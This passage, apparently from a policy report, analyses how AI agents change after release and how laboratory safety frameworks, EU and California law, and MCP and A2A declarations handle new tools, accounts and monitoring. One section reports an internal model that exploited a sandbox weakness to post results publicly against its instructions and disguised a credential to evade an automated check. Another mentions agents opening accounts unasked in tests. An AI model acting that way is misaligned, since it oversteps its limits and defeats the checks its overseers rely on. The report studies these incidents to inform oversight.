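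The reply is convincing for leaks and spending, but it applies to fewer tools than it seems to. Many public tools run on someone else's server, so the agent has to send them data to use them. Under the limit on recipients, a person would have to approve every such call. The provider could relax the limit for harmless data, but the harness would then have to recognise which data are harmless, which is much harder than blocking the network. If the harness relied on each tool's own description to decide what was safe, the provider would also need a reason to trust that description.

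Limits on effects do even less to protect the quality of decisions. A tool that supplies typical salaries for each job might undervalue work done mostly by women. If the assistant used the tool's figures to assess applicants, its rankings could become less fair even though it had read nothing forbidden and sent nothing out. The high-risk requirements cover accuracy and bias, so the provider would need to test this tool on real recruitment tasks. The credit gate shows how such a test might work, but it can detect only the errors it measures.

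It is also uncertain whether the law would accept an envelope defined by effects. The FDA asks for specific, planned modifications, and "any tool that cannot send data out" is not very specific. Article 43(4) requires the provider to have determined the changes in advance, which fits a fixed library better than an open registry. CERRE's reading is more flexible, because it requires changes to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and a limit on effects could be one of these. A provider would have the strongest case for tools that run in a sandbox and do not influence decisions about people. For a tool that helps to rank applicants, naming the tool and testing it before release would be safer.

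## Developers' own release decisions and when they reopen them

The large laboratories that supply the models inside agents use frameworks they wrote themselves to decide whether to release a model. These frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. A laboratory that released the model inside an office assistant is therefore unlikely to have considered whether the assistant might leak contracts or rank job applicants unfairly.

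### How a laboratory decides

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four. The first covers AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that can replace the few specialists able to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers AI that dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, starting with AI itself.

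OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and models that might undermine human control.

To test whether a model has reached a threshold, the laboratory must assume what tools the model will have. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that approximate the most an attacker could get out of the model, with most refusals removed and the best scaffolding available at the time. Google DeepMind aims to test its models with the kind of scaffolding people are likely to build around them. A generous assumption can cover many later changes. If the tests included web search and a code sandbox, a customer who connects similar tools has probably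 not gone beyond what the laboratory tested.

However, better scaffolding may become available within months of the tests, and it can raise the same model's scores considerably. The tests also measure a model's ability to cause a catastrophe. Access to one company's contracts doesn't make a model better at biology, so the laboratory has no reason to test the effects of that access.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, with some redactions, in which it presents its evidence, describes its safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

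Crossing a capability threshold has fewer automatic consequences at Anthropic than it used to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not implement them. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear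 evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases, a new risk analysis may not change the release decision.

It can also be hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, examined the company's judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

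Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that five days after that review, Anthropic told investors it had met its research threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. If a re-assessment depends on crossing a threshold, it cannot happen until the developer judges that the threshold has been crossed, and outside experts may think that judgment is months late.

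### What reopens the decision

The three frameworks differ in what prompts a new analysis.

| Event | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | A public model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or an internal one that poses significantly greater risks | Any frontier model meant for outside release, or an agentic system, even an internal one, that substantially advances the frontier | The first outside release of a new frontier model |
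| Update to a model | Only if the result meets the test above | An update or smaller copy with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | A version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Elapsed time | A Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval | Regular tests, with no fixed interval |
| Changed conditions or features | No separate trigger | A significant change, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply | No separate trigger |
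| Tool added by a customer | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger |

When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses greater risks, it has 30 days to publish its analysis. Neither its policy nor OpenAI's list of covered changes makes an incident a separate trigger for reassessment. Either company can still act on an incident, and the evidence from it could show that an earlier analysis was wrong. Google DeepMind also expects to update its case for a model's safety after release, through further attack tests and revised ideas about the threats.

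Unlike the other triggers, a calendar deadline works even if nobody notices a change, but it can make testing less thorough. Anthropic originally required comprehensive tests every three months. In the first year, it finished one round three days late and used the extra time to get better results from the models. In October 2024, it changed the interval to six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. It said the shorter interval had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

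Post-training enhancements can include better ways of using a finished model as well as further training, so that trigger came close to accounting for capability a model gains from its surroundings while its weights stay the same. The current Risk Reports could also capture such gains, since they cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models at a given date. But they assess the models and Anthropic's own safeguards, so a customer's agent with unusual tools would not get a separate assessment.

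OpenAI's rule on new features comes closest to covering tools, but it concerns the conditions under which OpenAI deploys a model. If a provider adds tool use and planning to a chat system already on the market, as in CERRE's example, OpenAI's framework could require a new analysis because the provider makes the change for everyone. A company that connects its own personnel database to the model does not change OpenAI's conditions of deployment. None of the office assistant's five changes would therefore reopen the release decision at any of the three laboratories.

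There are good reasons for this. A laboratory with very many business customers could not repeat its biology tests every time one of them connects a calendar, and the results would rarely change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also claims that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is less likely to come from outside use than from internal use. Anthropic's staff may give a model access to the code and training of its successors, which a customer's office assistant would not have.

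The sabotage threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and Anthropic expects that it may one day apply to systems in government. A ministry could make an existing model fit that description by connecting it to enough of the ministry's systems. The policy's triggers for an extra analysis all concern models, so Anthropic would not have to consider the ministry's system before the next Risk Report. Even then, Anthropic might not know about it.

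### The Code of Practice names tools

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Its safety chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They commit to update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include:

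- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, access to additional tools or more computing power in use;
- people use the model differently, or build it into different systems, to a material extent;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new findings show that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate.

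Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, and the Code explicitly includes access to tools. If the provider deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. It must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. Signatories commit to running lighter tests between full assessments, at suitable points that they can define by time, computing power or affordances.

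The Code does not limit "additional tools" to those the provider supplies, so a customer's tools can count. A single customer's tool will almost never count, though, because the change has to undermine the case for accepting a systemic risk, which is one with a significant impact across the EU market. The office assistant's file-conversion account could be disastrous for the company that owns the files and still be far below that level.

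The rule makes more sense for a change across many customers. Suppose a provider judged its model safe partly because few customers let it make payments, and a year later 40% do. Although no single customer has done anything unusual, the original justification may no longer hold, and the provider should update the report. But it would need figures on its customers' tools to know this, and the duty applies only once it has reasonable grounds to believe the justification no longer holds.

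### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

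The phrase resembles the AI Act's "substantial modification", but SB 53 does not define it. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report. It must review the framework at least once a year and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer therefore sets its own threshold for a new report, and the law as written does not prevent it from choosing one that is hard to meet. The state can penalise the developer for ignoring the threshold it chose.

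The triggers in a laboratory's best-known safety policy may not be the binding ones. Anthropic says that when laws such as SB 53 use their own definitions and thresholds, it handles them in separate compliance frameworks.

A customer that adds a tool has no duty under these rules, because it has not trained a frontier model. The developer could in principle treat new tools that it supplies as a substantial modification, since SB 53 does not limit the term to new weights. The law is much harder to read as covering tools that the developer did not supply, because the trigger is the developer's own deployment of a modified version.

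### One third of the original training compute

EU law can also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, this happens if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

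If a laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its own letters with 10²¹ operations is below the threshold by a factor of 10,000. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the new training data.

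Connecting a model to tools uses no training compute, even if a company gives it 500 of them, along with a company credit card and administrator rights over the company's network. Training the model to use the tools better would count as training compute, but it usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training.

This makes some sense, because the criterion determines who is the provider of the *model*. That provider has to document matters such as how it trained the model, and a company that only connected a database knows nothing about that. The AI Act instead covers connected tools in its rules for systems. But its rules on substantial modification don't cover assistants that are not high-risk, so adding a tool to such an assistant triggers neither the model rules nor the system rules.

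### Measuring the change in behaviour

Compute only roughly indicates how much a model's behaviour has changed, because a long training run may barely alter a model, while a short one can make it comply with requests it used to refuse. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. Their study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, does not represent the Commission's position.

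Their preferred method is to give the original and the modified model a score for each of four broad cognitive domains, and then add up the differences. If the original's scores are *C*ₒ and the modified model's are *C*ₐ, the distance between them is

d(*C*ₒ, *C*ₐ) = Σᵢ |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ|.

Above some threshold, the modified model would count as a new one. Successive changes in the same direction accumulate in this sum. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and five updates each raise one score by 0.2. Each update falls below the threshold when compared with the previous version, but the fifth version differs from the original by 1.0. A regulator would catch this only if it always compared the latest version with the assessed version.

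Like the single trustworthiness level in Ferrario's criterion, the sum can hide a dangerous change. A model that improves by 0.3 in all four domains and one that improves by 1.2 in a single domain both have a distance of 1.2, although the second may have gained a dangerous specialism. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider using the largest single difference, which would be 0.3 for the first model and 1.2 for the second, but they prefer the sum because it reflects every domain and accumulates.

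A second method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It corrects for the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, if both models get 80% of four-option questions right, the expected agreement is about 65%. If they choose the same option 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option. This method can detect narrow changes that broad scores miss, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

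Since such tests take time, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider quicker proxies, including the cost of the modification and the amount of computation and data it uses. They outline experiments to check whether a proxy predicts the change in behaviour, such as storing a model's weights at lower and lower precision and measuring its scores each time. They do not report running any of these experiments, and they leave every threshold to policymakers, so the study offers no evidence for or against a threshold of one third.

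Pacchiardi and colleagues treat scaffolding and tool use as techniques that change a model's affordances without modifying the model. Similarly, they argue that when a chatbot remembers facts about its user, the model has only received different input, although they accept that the AI *system* may have adapted.

An assessor could apply their method to a whole agent by running the same tests before and after it gets a new tool. This would detect the effect of a much better harness. It would probably miss change D, because an account on a file-conversion service does not make an assistant better at reasoning. The assessor would need a separate record of which data the agent can reach and where it can send them. A capability test could also miss a drop in the agent's willingness to refuse harmful requests, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding tendencies to the profile in future work.

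Before releasing a model that learns in use, a provider would ideally prove that further training could change its behaviour only by a limited amount. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. This is a reason to test each update before it takes effect, rather than approve the model's future learning in advance based on a forecast.

### OpenAI's long-running model

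In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reopened one of its own decisions because of what a model did in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, concerns an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of its staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

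Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it had instructions to report its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on a public site. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results on the public site. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past an automated check, and openly said that it was doing so. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not detected this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

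It then changed several things before it let staff use the model again:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which earlier versions did poorly.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

A monitor like this could also help with change D. A check on each individual action might allow both the new account and the conversion of a contract. A monitor that covers the whole sequence is more likely to catch the leak, if someone has specified which results are unacceptable.

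OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after it restored limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. This evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI gives no rates, the replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly, and the new safeguards were tested on the kinds of failure that had prompted them. The finding of no serious circumvention also relies partly on OpenAI's own monitoring.

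The case is strong evidence that a judgment made before use can be wrong from the first day. According to OpenAI, no customer connected a new tool and no update changed the model between the tests and the failures. The tests were too short to show what the model would do after being blocked for an hour. Longer tests would have helped, and OpenAI now plans to run them, but it concludes that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance.

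This supports adding a stage to the assessment rather than abandoning it. OpenAI's earlier decision to limit access kept failures few and visible, so the company could reverse its decision easily. OpenAI also controlled the model and the monitoring, and the users were its own employees. A company that runs another company's model in its own harness would itself have to notice failures and pause the agent.

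## What a provider can see of the tools and accounts connected to its agent

The model provider, the agent provider (which builds the harness) and the deployer of a commercial agent are often three different companies. How they have connected their systems determines whether any of them can notice that the agent has gained a tool.

### Four ways to set up an agent

A hosted agent runs on the agent provider's servers and reaches the deployer's data through connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as email or document storage. The deployer's administrator switches on each connector and grants it permissions. The provider can therefore record every connector and reconstruct the agent's full sequence of actions, though its contracts may limit what its staff can look at. It can't see what else happens inside the connected services. For example, it may know that the agent can read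 a company's document store, but not that someone moved the payroll files there last week.

A customer can also write its own harness and call a model through an application programming interface (API). The model provider then receives only the text that the harness sends to the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it usually cannot follow one agent through a task. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a companion to CERRE's paper on modifications, explains that many customers reach models through another company's cloud platform and may have no contract with the model's maker. CERRE (2025) suggests that such platforms could be pivotal for monitoring risk, although the AI Act barely addresses them.

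An agent on the user's own machine can use the files, programs and logged-in accounts it finds there. Its maker may still see a lot if the software sends data back. Anthropic, for example, can follow complete sessions of its coding agent Claude Code. The deployer may know less than the maker, because an employee can install such an agent without telling the IT department.

The provider of an open-weights model publishes the trained network for anyone to download. It does not receive the requests sent to downloaded copies and may not know that a particular agent exists. The agent's operator can record everything the agent does, but outsiders learn only what the operator tells them.

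| Arrangement | Model provider can see | Agent provider can see | Deployer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent with provider-run connectors | Text that reaches the model | Connectors, permissions granted through them, and the full sequence of actions | Records in its own systems, and any logs the provider shares |
| Model called by a customer's harness | Text that reaches the model, often in unlinked requests | Everything in the harness, if it also runs it | Everything in the harness, if it runs it; otherwise what its supplier shares |
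| Agent on the user's machine | Text that reaches the model | What the software reports back | What it records on the machine |
| Open weights | Nothing | Everything in the harness, if it also runs it | Everything it chooses to record, if it runs the agent |

Real products can mix these arrangements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot supplies the platform and OpenAI the models, while each business chooses its agent's task and permissions. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

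### What a tool's name and description leave out

Suppose the office assistant runs in the deployer's own harness. For change B, the personnel database, the harness gives the model a tool called "staff_lookup" with the description "Finds an employee by name". The harness does not pass the database password to the model, which is good security practice. The model provider therefore receives the same text whether the password gives access to only names and phone numbers or to the whole personnel file, including sickness records.

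The provider can learn a little more from the results. If a sickness record comes back, the assistant can evidently read sickness records. But if only phone numbers come back for a month, the assistant may still have access to other data, and a database administrator can widen that access without changing the request.

Change C is harder to spot because it adds nothing to the list of tools. The code sandbox was there at release, and the assistant uses it to install the package and write the script. The model wrote the commands, so the model provider could find both steps in the text, but it would also have to realise that the assistant was keeping the script. When the assistant runs the script again next month, the request may contain only its file name, but whoever hosts the sandbox can look inside it.

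Anthropic had the same problem with its own data. It could see Claude ordering financial trades but could not tell whether anyone's system carried them out. An agent that seems to act alone may also have a person checking its work later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic cannot see.

### Accounts that appear in nobody's records

The file-conversion account in change D does not appear in the company's login system, because the company did not issue it. If the assistant signed up through an ordinary web page, the account will not appear among the provider's connectors either. The password is in the assistant's memory or in a file in its sandbox, and the only record of the manager's approval may be a line in an old chat.

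Network records might reveal the transfers, but who has those records depends on who runs the assistant. If the deployer runs it, the deployer's security staff could notice files going to an unfamiliar address. If the provider hosts it, the files leave from the provider's servers, so the transfers don't cross the deployer's network.

The conversion service has a record of the account, but it may not know that its customer is software. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven published stable identifying labels and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. So each party may have part of the information, but nobody has a record that this assistant can send confidential files to this service unattended.

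In change D, at least a manager knows that the account exists. When an agent opens an account without being asked, as happened in the AISI and Anthropic tests, the deployer may have no reason to look for it.

### What the published evidence covers

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of information about each of their 30 agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers up to 31 December 2025. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Among entries on safety, they found none for 135 of 240 (56%), and for 66% of those covering the business agents that most resemble the office assistant. Only four products had a published safety assessment of the agent itself rather than its model.

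The entries on monitoring matter most to a deployer. Ten agents gave users a detailed record of their actions, and six gave a summary of their reasoning without the details of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many business agents, the public documents did not show whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Of the 30 agents, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, so connecting outside tools was a normal feature.

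The index measures what companies publish, and a provider may monitor its agents closely without telling the public. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products' behaviour, and only four developers sent substantive comments on the draft entries. Some of the products will have changed since 2025. The evidence still suggests that a company choosing an agent often cannot find out beforehand what it will be able to monitor.

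Anthropic's study shows what a model provider can learn from its own traffic. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and had Claude rate each one using the surrounding text. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

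These figures are reassuring about the average call, but Anthropic's analysis would probably miss change D. It examined calls one at a time, and a request to convert a file looks harmless unless one knows that the file is a contract and that nobody approved the transfer. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. The analysis also dropped any group of actions with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous tool that only one company uses would not appear in the results.

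Anthropic lists further limits. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the figure for human involvement is an upper bound. The ratings do not distinguish real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups appear to be security tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and agents that make more calls count for more.

Anthropic could study its own product in much more depth because it supplies both the model and the harness. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, and argues that rules should not require a person to approve every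 action. Watching for trouble may be a sensible way to supervise coding, but it makes users less likely to remember when an agent installed a package or opened an account. A later Anthropic study drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

Neither the index nor Anthropic's study of autonomy surveyed deployers about the tools and accounts their agents have, so neither shows how many deployers could produce a complete list.

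### Duties to monitor and to inform

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

Under Article 26, as adopted in 2024, the deployer must use and monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The deployer must also keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months.

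The link to the instructions gives the provider some leverage. The maker of a high-risk office assistant could instruct customers to report any new data source or outgoing connection, and a customer that ignored this would not be using the system as instructed. The duty to keep logs helps less with change D, because neither the maker nor the deployer controls the conversion service's record of what it copied. But Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, so the assistant should arguably log the creation of the account. If the assistant is not high-risk, none of these duties applies.

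Under Article 25(2), the original provider must help the new provider, which is the company that made the change, including by giving it information. CERRE finds that the Act does not appear to impose any direct duty on that company to notify the original provider.

A deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider, so the deployer's duty to inform the provider may not ensure that the original maker learns of the change. The new provider must register the system in an EU database, where the original maker might find it. But the deployer may not realise it has become the provider, in which case it will neither register the system nor ask for help. The original maker could keep sending it updates tested only on the old configuration.

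CERRE also leaves open whether a provider must monitor its customers' use in order to detect modifications. It thinks monitoring every use may be impossible for a general-purpose system offered to many customers through an API. Even with few customers, the provider may know little about how they have integrated the system.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies it with tools, services or components to set out in a written agreement what information, access and assistance the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If every tool came with such an agreement, the provider would have a reasonably complete record of what its agent depends on.

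An agent can connect to an outside service in the middle of a task. Schnurr observes that the provider would struggle to get a written agreement from the operator of a web service, who may not know that a high-risk system is using it. It is unclear whether such services are exempt. Many are free to use, but that does not make them open source. In change D, the assistant presumably accepted the conversion service's standard terms, which are unlikely to cover help with a conformity assessment.

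CERRE also points out that the exception for providers that have ruled out high-risk changes applies to Article 25(2) but not to Article 25(4). The maker of the office assistant might therefore still owe assistance to a customer that builds the assistant into a recruitment system, even if the maker forbids high-risk use.

### Proposals for more visibility

Nannini and colleagues consider the most basic compliance task for the provider of a high-risk agent to be listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The maker of the office assistant could draw up this list at release, when the assistant has 12 tools. After that, the maker would need the deployer's help, and there are several ideas for getting the missing information.

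One option is to give agents identifiers that outside services can check. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index to sign its web requests cryptographically, so a website can use a published key to verify that a request came from that agent. If the office assistant did this, the conversion service would know that its new customer was an agent and could report misuse to the maker. But a signature does not show which files the agent can read, and requests from a script that connects to the internet by another route might not be signed. Providers also have a commercial reason to avoid identifiers, because websites can use them to turn agents away.

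Activity logs would reveal more, and a complete one could show when the assistant opened the account, which files it sent and that nobody approved them. It would also contain contracts, applicants' CVs and the minutes of internal meetings. A deployer could reasonably refuse to send all this to the provider, because doing so would create another copy of the data it wants to protect and would require a basis in data protection law for sharing the personal information.

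A better arrangement is for the deployer to keep the full log and send the provider a short notice without any of the content. For change D, the notice might read: "4 March, new outside recipient, receives confidential files, no approval for each file." From this, the provider could tell that one of the assumptions behind its assessment no longer holds. The notices would also cover rare cases, which aggregate statistics leave out to protect customers' privacy.

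A legal duty to send such notices would fill the gap that CERRE identified, and CERRE asks the AI Office to clarify who must notify whom. The workload depends on which changes must be reported. If 40 customers each connect one tool a week, the maker receives 2,080 notices a year, and many will concern tools as harmless as the one that numbers pages. Limiting the duty to new sources of outside text, new confidential data and new ways of sending data out would remove most of these. Some providers may still prefer not to receive notices, since a notice could later prove that they knew about a problem.

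Schnurr also warns that suppliers who cannot tell how much they will have to disclose about their trade secrets may refuse to serve high-risk systems at all, including medical ones that could do a lot of good. This is a stronger argument against open-ended requests for technical documents than against a one-line notice about a new connection.

A deployer with a duty to notify still cannot report an account it has not discovered. The harness would first have to detect and log the account, so a notification rule would achieve little for agents like the office assistant unless logging were also required.

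### When the deployer cannot see the provider's changes

Deployers have the reverse problem when a provider updates a system without explaining what changed. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title term for cases where the same input produces a different output after an update and even expert users cannot say why. The provider may have no usable record of the change, or the record may be too technical for the user or impossible to get in time.

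Their example is a hospital system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them or wait. New scanner software changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the system stays within the limits of its conformity assessment, but it now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who has not heard about the update decides to observe a patient who should have been transferred. The provider can show that the system was compliant, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

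Telling users about every update would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The provider measures the system on several dimensions, such as accuracy and stability across groups of patients, and collects the results at time *t* in a vector **m**(*t*). It discloses an update made at time *tᵢ* if

Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*tᵢ*)) > ε,

where *t*₀ is the date of deployment, Δ measures the distance between the two sets of results, and ε is a limit chosen for that setting. One simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.92, while the share of patients over 75 for whom the system recommends a transfer goes from 0.30 to 0.42. The distance is 0.14, so with a limit of 0.10 the provider must disclose the update. Accuracy alone would have given 0.02 and no disclosure.

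The rule depends on what the provider chooses to measure, and a provider that does not track elderly patients separately will miss the change. The provider also has an interest in setting a high limit. Because each update is compared with the first version, a system that differs greatly from that version would trigger a notice at every later update, even after users have adapted. The provider could avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that users acknowledged. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the framework with invented cases and have not tested whether it helps real users.

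One proposal is to show doctors a short message on the screen where they make the decision, and to keep a fuller record for auditors. A similar message could tell users of the office assistant that its summaries of long contracts may differ from last week's.

Agents make the measurement harder. The maker of the office assistant can compare how the old and new models use the 12 tools it knows about, but one customer has added a personnel database, and another customer's assistant depends on a script it wrote for itself. An update that changes nothing in the maker's tests could still make that script fail, or change how the assistant uses sickness records. The maker could give customers the tests to run on their own versions before the update takes effect, though a small company may have nobody who can run them.

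## Declared tool lists and agent cards as evidence for re-assessment

A small company may not be able to run tests every time its agent changes, but it can check how the agent's tools are described. Many tools and some agents have published machine-readable declarations, and a program can almost instantly compare the current declaration with the one recorded at the assessment. The comparison is useful only if the declarations are accurate and cover the facts that affect risk.

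### What a tool list contains

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), programs called servers offer tools to agents. The agent's harness requests a server's list of tools, and the model chooses from that list. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits.

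According to the official tools page of the Model Context Protocol, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the parameters it accepts, such as a file and an output format. The server can also add behaviour hints, known as annotations. There are four of these besides a display title:

| Hint | What it tells the harness | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
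| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

The assumptions are deliberately cautious. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) acknowledge in a March blog post that many servers provide no hints and that harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. The protocol also requires harnesses to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

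A server can change its tool list at any time. According to the July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a harness now receives change notices only if it opens a subscription and asks for them. Each list also has a freshness time, during which the harness may reuse a saved copy. If the server sets this to an hour, a harness without a subscription could work from an outdated list for that long.

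Other rules in the current version make lists easier to compare. Servers should always return the tools in the same order, and the list is no longer allowed to vary between connections. It can still depend on the login, so a company has to fetch both lists with the same account. If someone gives that account wider permissions, new tools may appear even though the server's software hasn't changed.

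### What an agent card contains

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent pass work to another. For example, the office assistant might send a letter to a translation company's agent. The assistant's harness can first read the other agent's card, a file published at a standard web address. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists required fields including the agent's name, description, version, addresses and skills. Login methods and a digital signature are optional.

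Other agents use the skills listed on an agent card, such as "translates business letters", to decide what work to send. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a principle of "opaque execution", under which agents need not share their plans or how their tools work. A translation agent could therefore gain web search or a new model while its card stays the same.

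The card's version number helps only if its publisher updates it. The site specification.website advises publishers to raise it when a skill's identifier, an address or a capability changes. Some copies of the card also omit fields. The trimmed copy in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* has only the name, description, addresses, version and skills, so a company comparing such copies would miss a new login method.

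### The facts that are missing

Tool lists and agent cards help software to find and call a service, which takes much less information than a risk assessment.

| Fact an assessor needs | Tool list | Agent card |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool or agent does | Description and input schema | Description and skills |
| Whether it can delete or overwrite things | Optional hint | No field |
| Whether it deals with outsiders | Optional hint | No field |
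| What its own accounts may do | No field | No field; the login methods are for its callers |
| Which data it can reach | Only if the description mentions it | Only if the description mentions it |
| Whether anyone can undo its actions | No field | No field |
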